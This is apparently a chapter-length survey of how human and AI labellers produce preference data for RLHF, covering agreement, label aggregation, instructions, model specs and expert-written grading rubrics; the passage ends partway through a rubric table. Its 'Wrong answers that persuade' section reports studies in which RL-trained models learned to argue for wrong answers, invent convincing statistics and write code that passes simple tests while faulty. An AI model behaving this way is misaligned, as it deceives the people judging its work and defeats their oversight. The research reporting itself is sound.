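Labellers' software might also affect their judgments. Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, asked six trained labellers at Google what would make their work easier, then built a more readable interface. Selecting a word highlighted it throughout the article and its five summaries, which made it quicker to see whether a summary covered a point.

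Agreement fell from an average kappa of 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one, with 500 documents for each. This is weak evidence against highlighting, because the task also changed. Labellers picked one best summary in the old interface but ranked as many of the top summaries as they liked in the new one. They also had six months' experience with the old interface and none with the new. Over the last 100 judgments with the new interface, kappa recovered to 0.52.

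The software's logs were more informative than the labellers' opinions. All six said highlighting was useful, but one never used it, and another accounted for 509 of the 1,836 highlighted words. Gooding and colleagues suspect that employees felt they should praise the new tool. They also found a relationship between how often labellers changed their top choice before submitting it and how well they agreed. A developer could use these changes to find difficult items without asking labellers how confident they were.

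Discussion seems to improve agreement more reliably, as it did for OpenAI's researchers when they judged summaries in 2020. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar procedure on edited images. Four experts ranked the images alone, and eight others worked in pairs, with each pair discussing the images until they agreed on a ranking.

| Quality judged | All four individuals agreed | All four pairs agreed |
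|---|---|---|
| Following the instruction | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Leaving the rest of the image unchanged | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Overall quality | 79.1% | 90.3% |

The largest gain from working in pairs was on unwanted changes to the image, which are often small distortions in the background. Luo and colleagues attribute it to partners catching details that one person would miss. A labeller checking a long answer for invented facts can miss details too, although the experiment did not include text. Pairs need twice as many people and more time per item, and the researchers did not compare them with two people judging each image independently. Individual experts matched the majority's ranking on overall quality 95.3% of the time, against 97.1% for pairs, so the gain over an ordinary majority vote may be modest.

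### Wrong answers that persuade

Labellers can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Human feedback is not gold standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) gives evidence that people approve flawed answers if the wording is assertive. A policy trained on such approvals might learn to sound right instead of being right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this on tasks with known answers.

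In the reading task, 35 labellers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was correct. They could consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens and read the model's argument for one of the answers. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. Labellers earned more for correct judgments. They judged models with 7 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version they were judging.

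For reading, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before → after | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
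|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, approval of the models' output rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models got hardly any better at the tasks. Labellers had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than chance. The models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. One invented statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the labeller cited them as the reason for agreeing. The models' programs also became harder to read, so students relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

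In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. After correcting the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a LessWrong post about the critique, they say they do not dispute the general argument that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

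The experiments had bugs in the training, so they are poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But the judgments came from real people, and experienced readers and programmers accepted about half to two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers when they had only a few minutes.

Labellers with more time, more expertise or better tools might make fewer of these mistakes. The evidence is strongest for tools. In OpenAI's earlier experiments, model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and bugs in code. However, Wen and colleagues point out that most tests of such help have not used subtle, misleading errors.

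More time should help with reading, since the answer key came from people who had no time limit. But the judgments behind the first reward model also came from people without a time limit, and the policy trained on it still misled labellers, though the bugs may have contributed. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but were still misled. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare experts with novices. When they rewarded the models for correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This result favours formats in which labellers can check facts or run thorough tests before they judge.

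### A 60 to 40 split

Discussion and better tools help when a labeller has missed something, but they cannot settle differences in taste, such as the one over religious and secular replies. The usual ways of combining labels hide these differences.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues recorded each preference as a number from −3 to 3, with no zero. They kept the three most similar numbers for each pair of answers and rounded their average. They then dropped pairs where the three numbers spanned more than two points or the rounded average was zero. For example, if two labellers slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second, the numbers were −1, −1 and 1, which average to zero after rounding, so the pair was dropped. Together, these rules left only pairs on which all the retained labels favoured the same answer. Kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.878, largely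 because the researchers had removed the disagreement, including any that came from differences in taste.

Suppose 100 people compare a secular and a religious reply to someone who is grieving, and 60 prefer the secular one. If the developer records only the majority's choice, the reward model trains on the same record as if all 100 had agreed. If the developer keeps every vote, the Bradley-Terry model scores the secular reply higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same whether 40 people firmly preferred the religious reply or all 100 found the replies almost equally good and each had a 60% chance of picking the secular one. Always giving the secular reply would give 40 people the wrong reply in the first case but hardly matter to anyone in the second. The developer can tell these cases apart only by asking the same people repeatedly or by keeping track of who chose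 what.

Reinforcement learning can turn this modest lead into a policy that nearly always writes the secular reply. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, weighted by β, the best possible policy multiplies the starting model's odds of writing one reply over the other by e^(difference in reward / β). If the starting model writes both replies equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the policy writes the secular reply 98% of the time. The policy would match the 60 to 40 split only if β were 1.

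Ratings would not avoid the problem, and they could even produce a different winner. Suppose the same people rate the two replies, and a third that mixes both approaches, from 1 to 7:

| Reply | Rating from the 60 | Rating from the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 6 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Religious | 3 | 7 | 4.6 |
| Mixed | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The secular reply beats each of the others by 60 votes to 40 in comparisons but has the lowest average rating. People's preferences are the same in both formats, but a reward model trained on the ratings would score the mixed reply highest, even though it is nobody's first choice.

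In the Community Alignment dataset, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, and the records link each labeller's choices across a median of 26 conversations. A developer can use the data to estimate how divided people are over a prompt, or to train a model that adapts to different users.

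## How instructions to labellers change the data

Labellers' choices also depend on what the developer tells them to value. Suppose a user asks, "Which hay fever tablet won't make me sleepy at work?" Answer A names three tablets, compares how long each lasts and adds, without a source, that the first is safe to take with alcohol. Answer B suggests asking a pharmacist for a non-drowsy tablet and trying it on a day off.

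Suppose a labeller is comparing two responses, and A answers the question much more fully than B but includes a remark about alcohol that has no source and isn't common knowledge. If the instructions put helpfulness first, the labeller picks A. If they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, the labeller has to find out whether the remark is true, because a false one could hurt someone. If they put avoiding unsupported information first, the labeller picks B without checking the remark.

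| What the instructions put first | Choice if the remark is false | Choice if the remark is true |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | A |
| Truthfulness and harmlessness | B | A |
| Unsupported information | B | B |

InstructGPT's labellers used the first order for training data and the second for the final evaluations, and WebGPT's labellers used the third. Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines*, a template from a company that supplies labellers, ranks helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness "in that order" and asks labellers to explain any trade-offs in writing. The definitions of the criteria also matter. Mercor treats including all the relevant information as part of accuracy, so a fuller answer can do better on both helpfulness and accuracy.

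Suppose labellers judge many pairs like this one. If they pick the fuller answer 80% of the time because their instructions put helpfulness first, the Bradley-Terry formula sets its reward ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, above the other answer's. If they pick it only 20% of the time because their instructions put avoiding unsupported information first, its reward is 1.39 below the other answer's. Reinforcement learning would encourage unsourced details in the first case and discourage them in the second.

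Instructing labellers to put truthfulness first creates a problem for the reward model, which is given the text but usually can't look anything up. Suppose one answer in each pair includes a factual remark that the other leaves out. If half of these remarks are true, labellers who check them carefully will pick the fuller answer about half the time. A reward model that can't distinguish true remarks from false ones will then score the two kinds of answer equally, and the labellers' checking will have been wasted.

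### The labeller's own view or the developer's standard

Instructions also determine whose opinion a label records. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive instructions, which ask for the labeller's own view, from prescriptive ones, which ask the labeller to apply a written standard. The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three equal groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

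| Question | Guidance | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Asking people to apply criteria increased agreement only when the researchers spelled the criteria out. People given only a short definition agreed no more than people giving their own views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues conclude that labellers with little guidance tend to fall back on personal opinion. A developer who writes a one-line standard may therefore collect opinions and mistake them for judgements based on the standard. The high agreement under detailed guidelines shows that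 people applied them consistently, but not that the guidelines define hate speech well.

Asking for labellers' own views suits a developer who wants to learn how opinions vary or to train a model that adapts to different users. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people disagreed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language is, but in every country rated support for mass murder as very harmful. Collecting a representative range of opinions is expensive because each item may need dozens or hundreds of labellers. Another study they cite collected judgments from 641 people, but on only 15 examples. It is also hard to tell whether an unusual label reflects a sincere minority view or a careless mistake.

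An imposed standard suits a company that has to apply one content policy to everybody. If labellers disagree, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the company can correct either problem. Outsiders can read the standard and object to it. However, guidelines are hard to write for cases nobody has seen yet, and labellers need training and enough time per item to look things up. Labellers also still rely on some personal judgment. In hate speech labelling, for example, targeted instructions have reduced racial bias but not eliminated it.

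Röttger and colleagues advise choosing explicitly between surveying labellers' opinions and having them apply a consistent policy. They do not consider either approach better, but data collected without a choice serves neither purpose. Many preference tasks do not specify an approach and ask only which answer is "better".

### Arguments for brief and detailed instructions

In 2022, Anthropic's researchers kept their instructions brief so that labellers could interpret helpfulness and harm for themselves. OpenAI also avoided exhaustive rules, but because nobody can predict everything users will type (*How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, 2023). The company gave ChatGPT's labellers a few categories of guidance and relied on the model to generalise from their ratings. The guidance ranged from specific rules, such as not completing requests for illegal content, to general ones,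 such as not taking a position on controversial topics. Staff met the labellers every week to answer questions and clarify the guidance.

Three years later, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argued in detail for explicit rules. The argument was about models, but much of it also applies to people. Two reasonable labellers can both try to choose the answer that is "helpful and safe" and still disagree about which requests a model should refuse. Greater intelligence would not settle this, because they disagree about values. Without a rule, each labeller decides the policy one item at a time, and nobody can debate it. OpenAI reports that its own staff often agree once they have described a trade-off precisely.

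OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. It wants the answer to help with the plan and note that the industry is heavily regulated. It counts it as a violation if the answer first asks the user to justify the business ethically. A labeller told only to prefer the more harmless answer could easily choose the one that OpenAI counts as a violation.

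Brief principles seem to leave labellers a lot of room for interpretation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which labellers had substantial discretion in interpreting such principles and often reached different judgments. In DeepMind's Sparrow project, people also agreed more about specific rules than about a general rule against harm. These findings favour detailed instructions when a developer wants consistent judgments, but not when the aim is to learn what labellers themselves mean by "helpful".

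### Examples that labellers copy

Detailed instructions usually contain examples, and labellers who write text may follow those examples too closely. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, studied 14 datasets of test items, mostly questions, that labellers had written. They found the most common word pattern among the examples in each set of instructions, then searched for it in the finished dataset. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the collected items had the pattern.

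| What the questions test | Pattern | Share of examples | Share of test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long events last | "How long" | 100% | 87.6% |
| Reasoning with numbers | "How many" yards, points, years and so on | 70% | 62.5% |
| Working out whom or what a text refers to | "What is the name" and variants | 36.4% | 60% |

These patterns were much less common in two of the tasks with no examples in the instructions. This is the best evidence that the examples caused the repetition, rather than the patterns just being the natural way to ask such questions. Adding more examples did not reliably prevent the repetition. In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the collected items than in the instructions, and four of the five had more examples than average.

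The repetition also affected the models. On six datasets, the researchers trained a smaller and a larger model only on items with the pattern. On new items, the smaller model scored an average of 8.6 points lower (out of 100) when the pattern was absent, and the larger one scored 4.4 points lower. Training on all the items reduced these gaps to 5.2 and about 1.5 points. Since the test sets had the same patterns as the training sets, overall scores overstated the models' ability.

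These models were far smaller than current ones, and the labellers were writing test questions. The result is still relevant to RLHF, where labellers write prompts and demonstrations after reading similar examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a growing pool of varied examples, showing each labeller a different random sample, and checking for repeated wording during collection.

### Changing the question

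Training or the wording of the question can also influence labellers who only make choices. Researchers usually assume, as the Atari researchers did in 2017, that people comparing clips of behaviour favour the clip that collects more reward. People may instead judge how good the decisions were. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to bring people's choices closer to the assumed formula without changing their goals.

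Participants learned a game in which a delivery vehicle loses one point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it starts two clips ten moves from the destination. In the first, it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends 13 moves away. In the second, it makes three moves straight towards the destination and ends seven away, with no coins on the route.

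- **Reward within the clip:** clip 1 scores −3 + 2 = −1 and clip 2 scores −3, so clip 1 wins.
- **Quality of the decisions:** if the vehicle then drives straight to its destination, clip 1 leads to a final total of −1 − 13 + 50 = 36 and clip 2 to −3 − 7 + 50 = 40. Clip 1 falls four points short of the best possible total, a shortfall called regret, so clip 2 wins.

The researchers tried several ways of steering people towards one basis or the other, each with a control group for comparison:

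| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards reward within the clip | Shift towards quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's reward or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, collected choices in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | No clear shift |

Displaying the figures works only in an experiment, because a developer who could calculate the true reward would not need labellers. Teaching people is practical, but the researchers suspect that those who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second game were worn out. The control group's choices in that experiment also already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

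The control question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly towards the path with more reward within the clip. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that moved the vehicle at random, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to draw attention to where the vehicle ended up. This wording unintentionally moved choices significantly towards the path with better decisions. Developers therefore have to test a new wording rather than rely on how it reads.

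Choices that fitted the formula better usually trained better reward models, though not always. Teaching people to add up the reward within a clip led to worse reward models. These results are tentative because most groups had only nine or ten people. They matter most for tasks with many steps, because the two ways of judging are largely the same when a labeller compares single answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people changed their judgments when they believed they were training a system. Some overrode their own views to teach the system a norm they thought it should have. Telling labellers what their work is for can therefore change the data, even if the question stays the same.

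### Brief and detailed prompts for an AI labeller

A person who has read detailed guidelines cannot forget them and judge the same items again. A model can, which allows a cleaner comparison. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 model choose between pairs of answers that people had already compared. The brief prompt essentially asked which answer was better, while the detailed one resembled the instructions that human labellers receive. The researchers measured how often the model made the same choice as the person:

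| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Brief, two examples | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed, eight examples | 69.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 items, so each figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Without examples, the detailed prompt helped a little with summaries and made almost no difference to the other tasks. Lee and colleagues suggest that guidance helped the model more with summaries because they are more complex to judge.

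OpenAI's labellers had compared the summaries under detailed instructions, while Anthropic's had judged helpfulness and harmlessness under brief ones. The detailed prompt may have worked better for summaries partly because it resembled the instructions OpenAI's labellers had followed. Lee and colleagues did not test this.

Examples helped only with harmlessness, and including eight reduced agreement on summaries by 7.6 points. To check whether the choice of examples was to blame, the researchers tried ten different single examples with the brief prompt for summaries, but the best only matched the result without any. They suspect that the model could already interpret the task and that the examples interfered. People may respond differently because they can ask questions about an example, but they also get tired or skip parts of long instructions.

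### From private guidelines to the Model Spec

Research papers often print their labelling instructions, but OpenAI initially kept the ones for ChatGPT private. In February 2023, after complaints of political bias, it released the part on political and controversial topics, which told labellers not to favour any political group. timboucher.ca's *Response to OpenAI's How AI Systems Should Behave Who Gets to Decide* (2023) notes that the document was dated July 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. It also quotes an item about a user who wanted an argument for using more fossil fuels, which the model was supposed to provide "without qualifiers".

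In May 2024, OpenAI published a much broader document, the first draft of its *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave. The *Model Spec* states that researchers and labellers were meant to use it as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. OpenAI had not yet used it in that form, though it had based parts on its existing RLHF documentation. OpenAI was also working on ways for models to learn directly from the document.

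The draft settles some conflicts that earlier labellers had to resolve using a general order of priorities. It separates rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A rule against helping with illegal activity covers requests for shoplifting tips. InstructGPT had complied with such a request.

OpenAI published its Model Spec but not its preference data. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* notes that complex contracts with suppliers often restrict such data. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with the Spec, but if the two differ, they usually cannot tell whether the instructions, the labellers or the training method caused the difference.

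By March 2026, OpenAI was describing the Model Spec's purpose differently. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec's main readers are people, and lists employees, users, developers, researchers and policymakers, but not labellers. OpenAI uses several methods to train models to follow the Spec and checks them against it with a set of test scenarios, but does not say which parts labellers receive as instructions. It usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models, so some mismatch between the Spec and the models' behaviour is deliberate.

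A written standard can also affect training without human labellers, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, where a model applies written principles to judge harmlessness. On some tasks, labels from models can replace human ones. Lee and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a policy trained on PaLM 2's labels to those from the fine-tuned starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. They estimated that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much. Liu and colleagues note that the method still depends on how well the model's judgments match people's and how its biases affect training.

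On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions do not cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the revision removed much of the detailed style guidance and added a section on using context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what people want. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report citing Reuters, says current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and OpenAI is exploring new training methods.

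If labellers work from the revised Spec, they will have less guidance when two equally good answers differ only in length or tone. They would decide more of those comparisons by their own tastes, such as a preference for longer answers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice but criticises many of its new examples because the right answer is too obvious. OpenAI had argued in March that good examples use hard prompts close to the line between acceptable and unacceptable answers. An easy example may illustrate a principle, but it does little to help a labeller with cases where people disagree.

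### Learning and applying the guidelines

Long guidelines are useful only if labellers have time to learn and consult them, and many say they do not. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the tech workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. In the survey, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short to do the work accurately. The report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as one of the ways workers lack control over their work.

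The union's survey included people who rate search results as well as those who label text for language models, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually dissatisfied. Time pressure is still a plausible cause of poor labels, and OpenAI attributed the copied summaries of 2019 to labellers rushing.

Frequent changes of project add to the difficulty. In an account excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired for and dismissed from seven AI training projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. If the projects ran one after another, Fowler had to learn a new set of expectations about every two weeks. During a project, Fowler could queue on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Projects ended without warning, and Fowler then lost access to the chat channel and shared documents. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers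 as much notice as possible.

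## Expert-written tasks, grading criteria and recorded work, 2025 to 2026

From about 2025, AI companies hired large numbers of professionals to describe good answers to individual prompts, in enough detail for a model to grade other attempts at them. Labelling instructions, by contrast, describe good answers in general.

By then, models had caught up with ordinary labellers on many tasks. Meta noticed in 2023 that its model's answers were often as good as the demonstrations it was buying. A labeller with no legal training adds little by choosing between two competent answers about a lease. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), an article for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes growing concern around the start of 2025 that progress was levelling off. Training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable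 to be useful. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check the result, so models could learn by trial and error. AI companies then spent billions of dollars on professionals who could write similarly exact tests for other work.

Reinforcement learning also needs a score for every new attempt, and people can't score attempts fast enough. A reward model trained on comparisons can, but Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that such models tend to learn superficial preferences, such as for longer answers, and need many comparisons. They instead use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for one prompt. A language model checks each attempt against the rubric, so one person's work on a prompt can be used to score thousands of answers that the person never sees.

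### Writing the prompt, the answer and the checklist

A former journalist whom Dzieza calls Katya joined a project at Mercor, the supplier of labellers, where hundreds of people were doing the same task:

1. Write a request that someone might make of a chatbot.
2. Write the ideal answer.
3. List in detail the criteria that define that answer.
4. Pass everything to other labellers for review.

Each task took several hours. Managers called the customer only "the client", so Katya did not know whose model the work would train.

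Other projects divide the work among labellers. Some grade rubrics, some use rubrics to grade a chatbot's answers, and some write the ideal answer, or "golden output", to fit a rubric someone else wrote. A labeller may also have to explain every step behind a golden output in the style of a chatbot's reasoning, as an example for models to follow.

### Scoring an answer

Each criterion carries points, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for a fault. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, use this formula:

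score = points for all the criteria the answer meets ÷ total of the positive points

Take the two answers about non-drowsy hay fever tablets: A, which was fuller but included an unsourced remark about alcohol, and B, which suggested asking a pharmacist. A rubric might treat them like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a suitable tablet | 5 | Met | Not met |
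| Suggests trying it on a day off | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Compares how long tablets last | 2 | Met | Not met |
| Claims without a source that a tablet is safe with alcohol | −4 | Met | Not met |
| **Score** | | **3 out of 10** | **3 out of 10** |

Answer A meets the first, third and fourth criteria and earns 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 points. A would beat B with a penalty of 3 and lose to B with a penalty of 5. Whoever sets the points decides how to weigh helpfulness against unsupported claims for each prompt, whereas comparison tasks use general instructions for this.

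Gunjal and colleagues trained their policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy generates several answers to one prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. If four answers score 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the average is 0.5, so training makes the last more likely and the first two less likely. If all four get full marks, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The same happens with a pass-or-fail check when every answer fails, whereas a rubric can still give the best of them partial credit.

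This probably explains why some customers want rubrics only for prompts that their models cannot yet handle, which labellers call "stumpers". Dzieza's interviewees found stumpers hard to write. Models that could answer advanced physics questions might still recommend changing between train lines that do not connect. A labeller with a master's degree in linguistics used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 the model could find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language, and one rubric a week was a good result before the project ended.

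### HealthBench and its physicians

The best-known expert rubrics belong to HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a similar Chinese medical test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. The physicians came from 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025).

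*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results, checking 41,180 criteria in total. Physicians had written 85% of these criteria for a single conversation each, and the rest were shared across conversations. About 30% of the criteria described content that an answer should avoid. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, judged each criterion in a separate request, so grading a summary took about 12 requests on average.

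The value of such a score depends on whether the grader ticks the boxes a physician would tick. OpenAI measured this with macro-F1, which combines the grader's accuracy on "met" and "not met" and gives both equal weight. For each verdict,

F1 = 2 × times both gave this verdict ÷ (times the grader gave it + times the physicians gave it)

Suppose physicians mark 70 criteria as met and 30 as not met. The grader agrees on 58 of the 70 and 18 of the 30, so it also marks 70 as met and 30 as not met in total. F1 is 116/140, or 0.83, for "met" and 36/60, or 0.60, for "not met", for an average of 0.71. The grader and the physicians agree on 76% of criteria, which gives a kappa of 0.43.

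GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on the real data, a score that *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes as close to physicians' agreement with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample with 6,200 physicians' grades and got 0.707. The grader is therefore about as good as a second physician, though agreement between physicians is a modest standard.

Breaking a judgment into small questions seems to help automatic graders agree with experts. *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of personal health assistants, compared two automatic graders with a panel of six experts. One grader scored whole answers according to general principles, and its intraclass correlation with the experts was 0.291, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The other answered yes-or-no questions and reached 0.876.

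Agreement on individual criteria does not show that the list of criteria is right. *GAPS* (2025), a competing medical test, objects that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted criteria without explaining why some mattered more than others, so standards may vary from item to item. GAPS uses software to derive its criteria from published medical guidelines. Readers can then see the reasons for each criterion, but the method is better suited to questions that guidelines cover than to, say, a frightened patient who needs a plain explanation.

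### Training on rubrics

HealthBench uses rubrics to test models, and Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI examined whether rubrics also work as rewards for training them. Paying physicians to write rubrics for a large training set was too expensive, so the team had OpenAI models write them from reference answers. The rubrics covered about 20,000 medical prompts and another 20,000 in science, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. The team trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and used GPT-4o-mini to grade its answers.

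One study compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In one, the grader checked each criterion and a formula added up the weights. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10. The single score did better overall, though it is harder to see where the points came from. A fixed list of general criteria for every prompt, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics for individual prompts because it left out what each question required.

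HealthBench already had human-written rubrics, so the researchers could also compare sources. They trained on about 3,500 of its conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| How they trained the policy | Score on HealthBench |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Grader's score from 1 to 10, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Grader's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Grader's score, with a model's rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
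| Grader's score, with the physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Grader's score, with a model's rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics worked about as well as the best model-written ones. A model wrote less useful rubrics when it had no reference answer, so much of the expert's contribution may be knowing the right answer rather than writing the rubric. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers did worst, although a rubric based on such answers did best. A developer who already has good demonstrations may therefore get more from them by turning them into grading criteria than by fine-tuning on them, at least for a small model and a few thousand prompts.

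These scores somewhat overstate how well the method works. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the final test, and the test also used rubrics, so a model that had learned to get high scores from this grader would also do well on the test. GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, avoids most of this problem. Training with rubrics still beat training with unguided scores there, but only by a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

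The weights that a rubric writer chooses mattered little. One version of the policy scored 37.2% with all criteria and importance labels, 38.8% without the labels, and 37.2% without the criteria that described faults. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the models had written vague fault criteria, because predicting how an answer will go wrong takes experience of the subject.

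### Rubrics for research reports

Reports with sources are harder to grade because many different reports could answer a question well. For ResearchRubrics, also from Scale AI, Sharma and colleagues had people write 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria without help from a model. One person drafted a prompt and its rubric, a second sent them back with comments until both people were satisfied, and a third reviewed the result independently. The writers had strong backgrounds in science or technology and chose subjects they knew, but were not specialists in each one.

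Each rubric has 20 to 43 criteria, weighted from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something an adequate report must contain, and lower positive weights mark desirable extras. The criteria cover explicit requests, whether the report combines its sources into an argument, whether the citations support the claims, and what a well-informed reader would expect without asking. For example, someone who asks about a medical treatment probably wants to know its side effects.

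The writer's knowledge matters most for those unstated expectations. Failures to meet them, together with failures to combine information, made up nearly half of the faults in reports from three commercial systems in 2025. Google's system scored highest, at 67.7%.

Nine people graded the same 303 reports as the automatic graders. When both could only mark a criterion as met or not met, their agreement, measured by macro-F1, was between 0.72 and 0.76. Allowing "partly met" lowered it to between 0.53 and 0.57. Some of this drop is expected because three options give more ways to disagree, but the extra option didn't make the ranking of the systems any clearer. Including short examples in a criterion raised agreement by one to three points, while having a model expand the wording lowered it by about 20 points.

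That last result seems to conflict with Gunjal and colleagues' success with rubrics written by models. The difference may be that their models wrote short criteria based on an expert's answer, while in ResearchRubrics a model elaborated on criteria that people had already finished, and added qualifications can change what a criterion requires.

The whole project took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per prompt. At $100 an hour, each prompt and its rubric would cost about $2,800. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cheaper method used in ResearchQA, which is to take criteria largely from published survey articles. ResearchQA covers 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with about 7.5 criteria per question, including checks on citations.

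### Meeting the criteria and missing the point

A rubric still only approximates what its writer wanted, so a model trained on it may earn points without doing the task properly. One rubric that Gunjal and colleagues print shows how this could happen. It accompanies a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid correction is risky.

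| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 |
| Shows the calculation before adjusting the dose | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and test results correctly | 3 |
| Notes that the results mean severe acidosis needing caution | 2 |
| Does not mention the risks of overcorrection | −1 |

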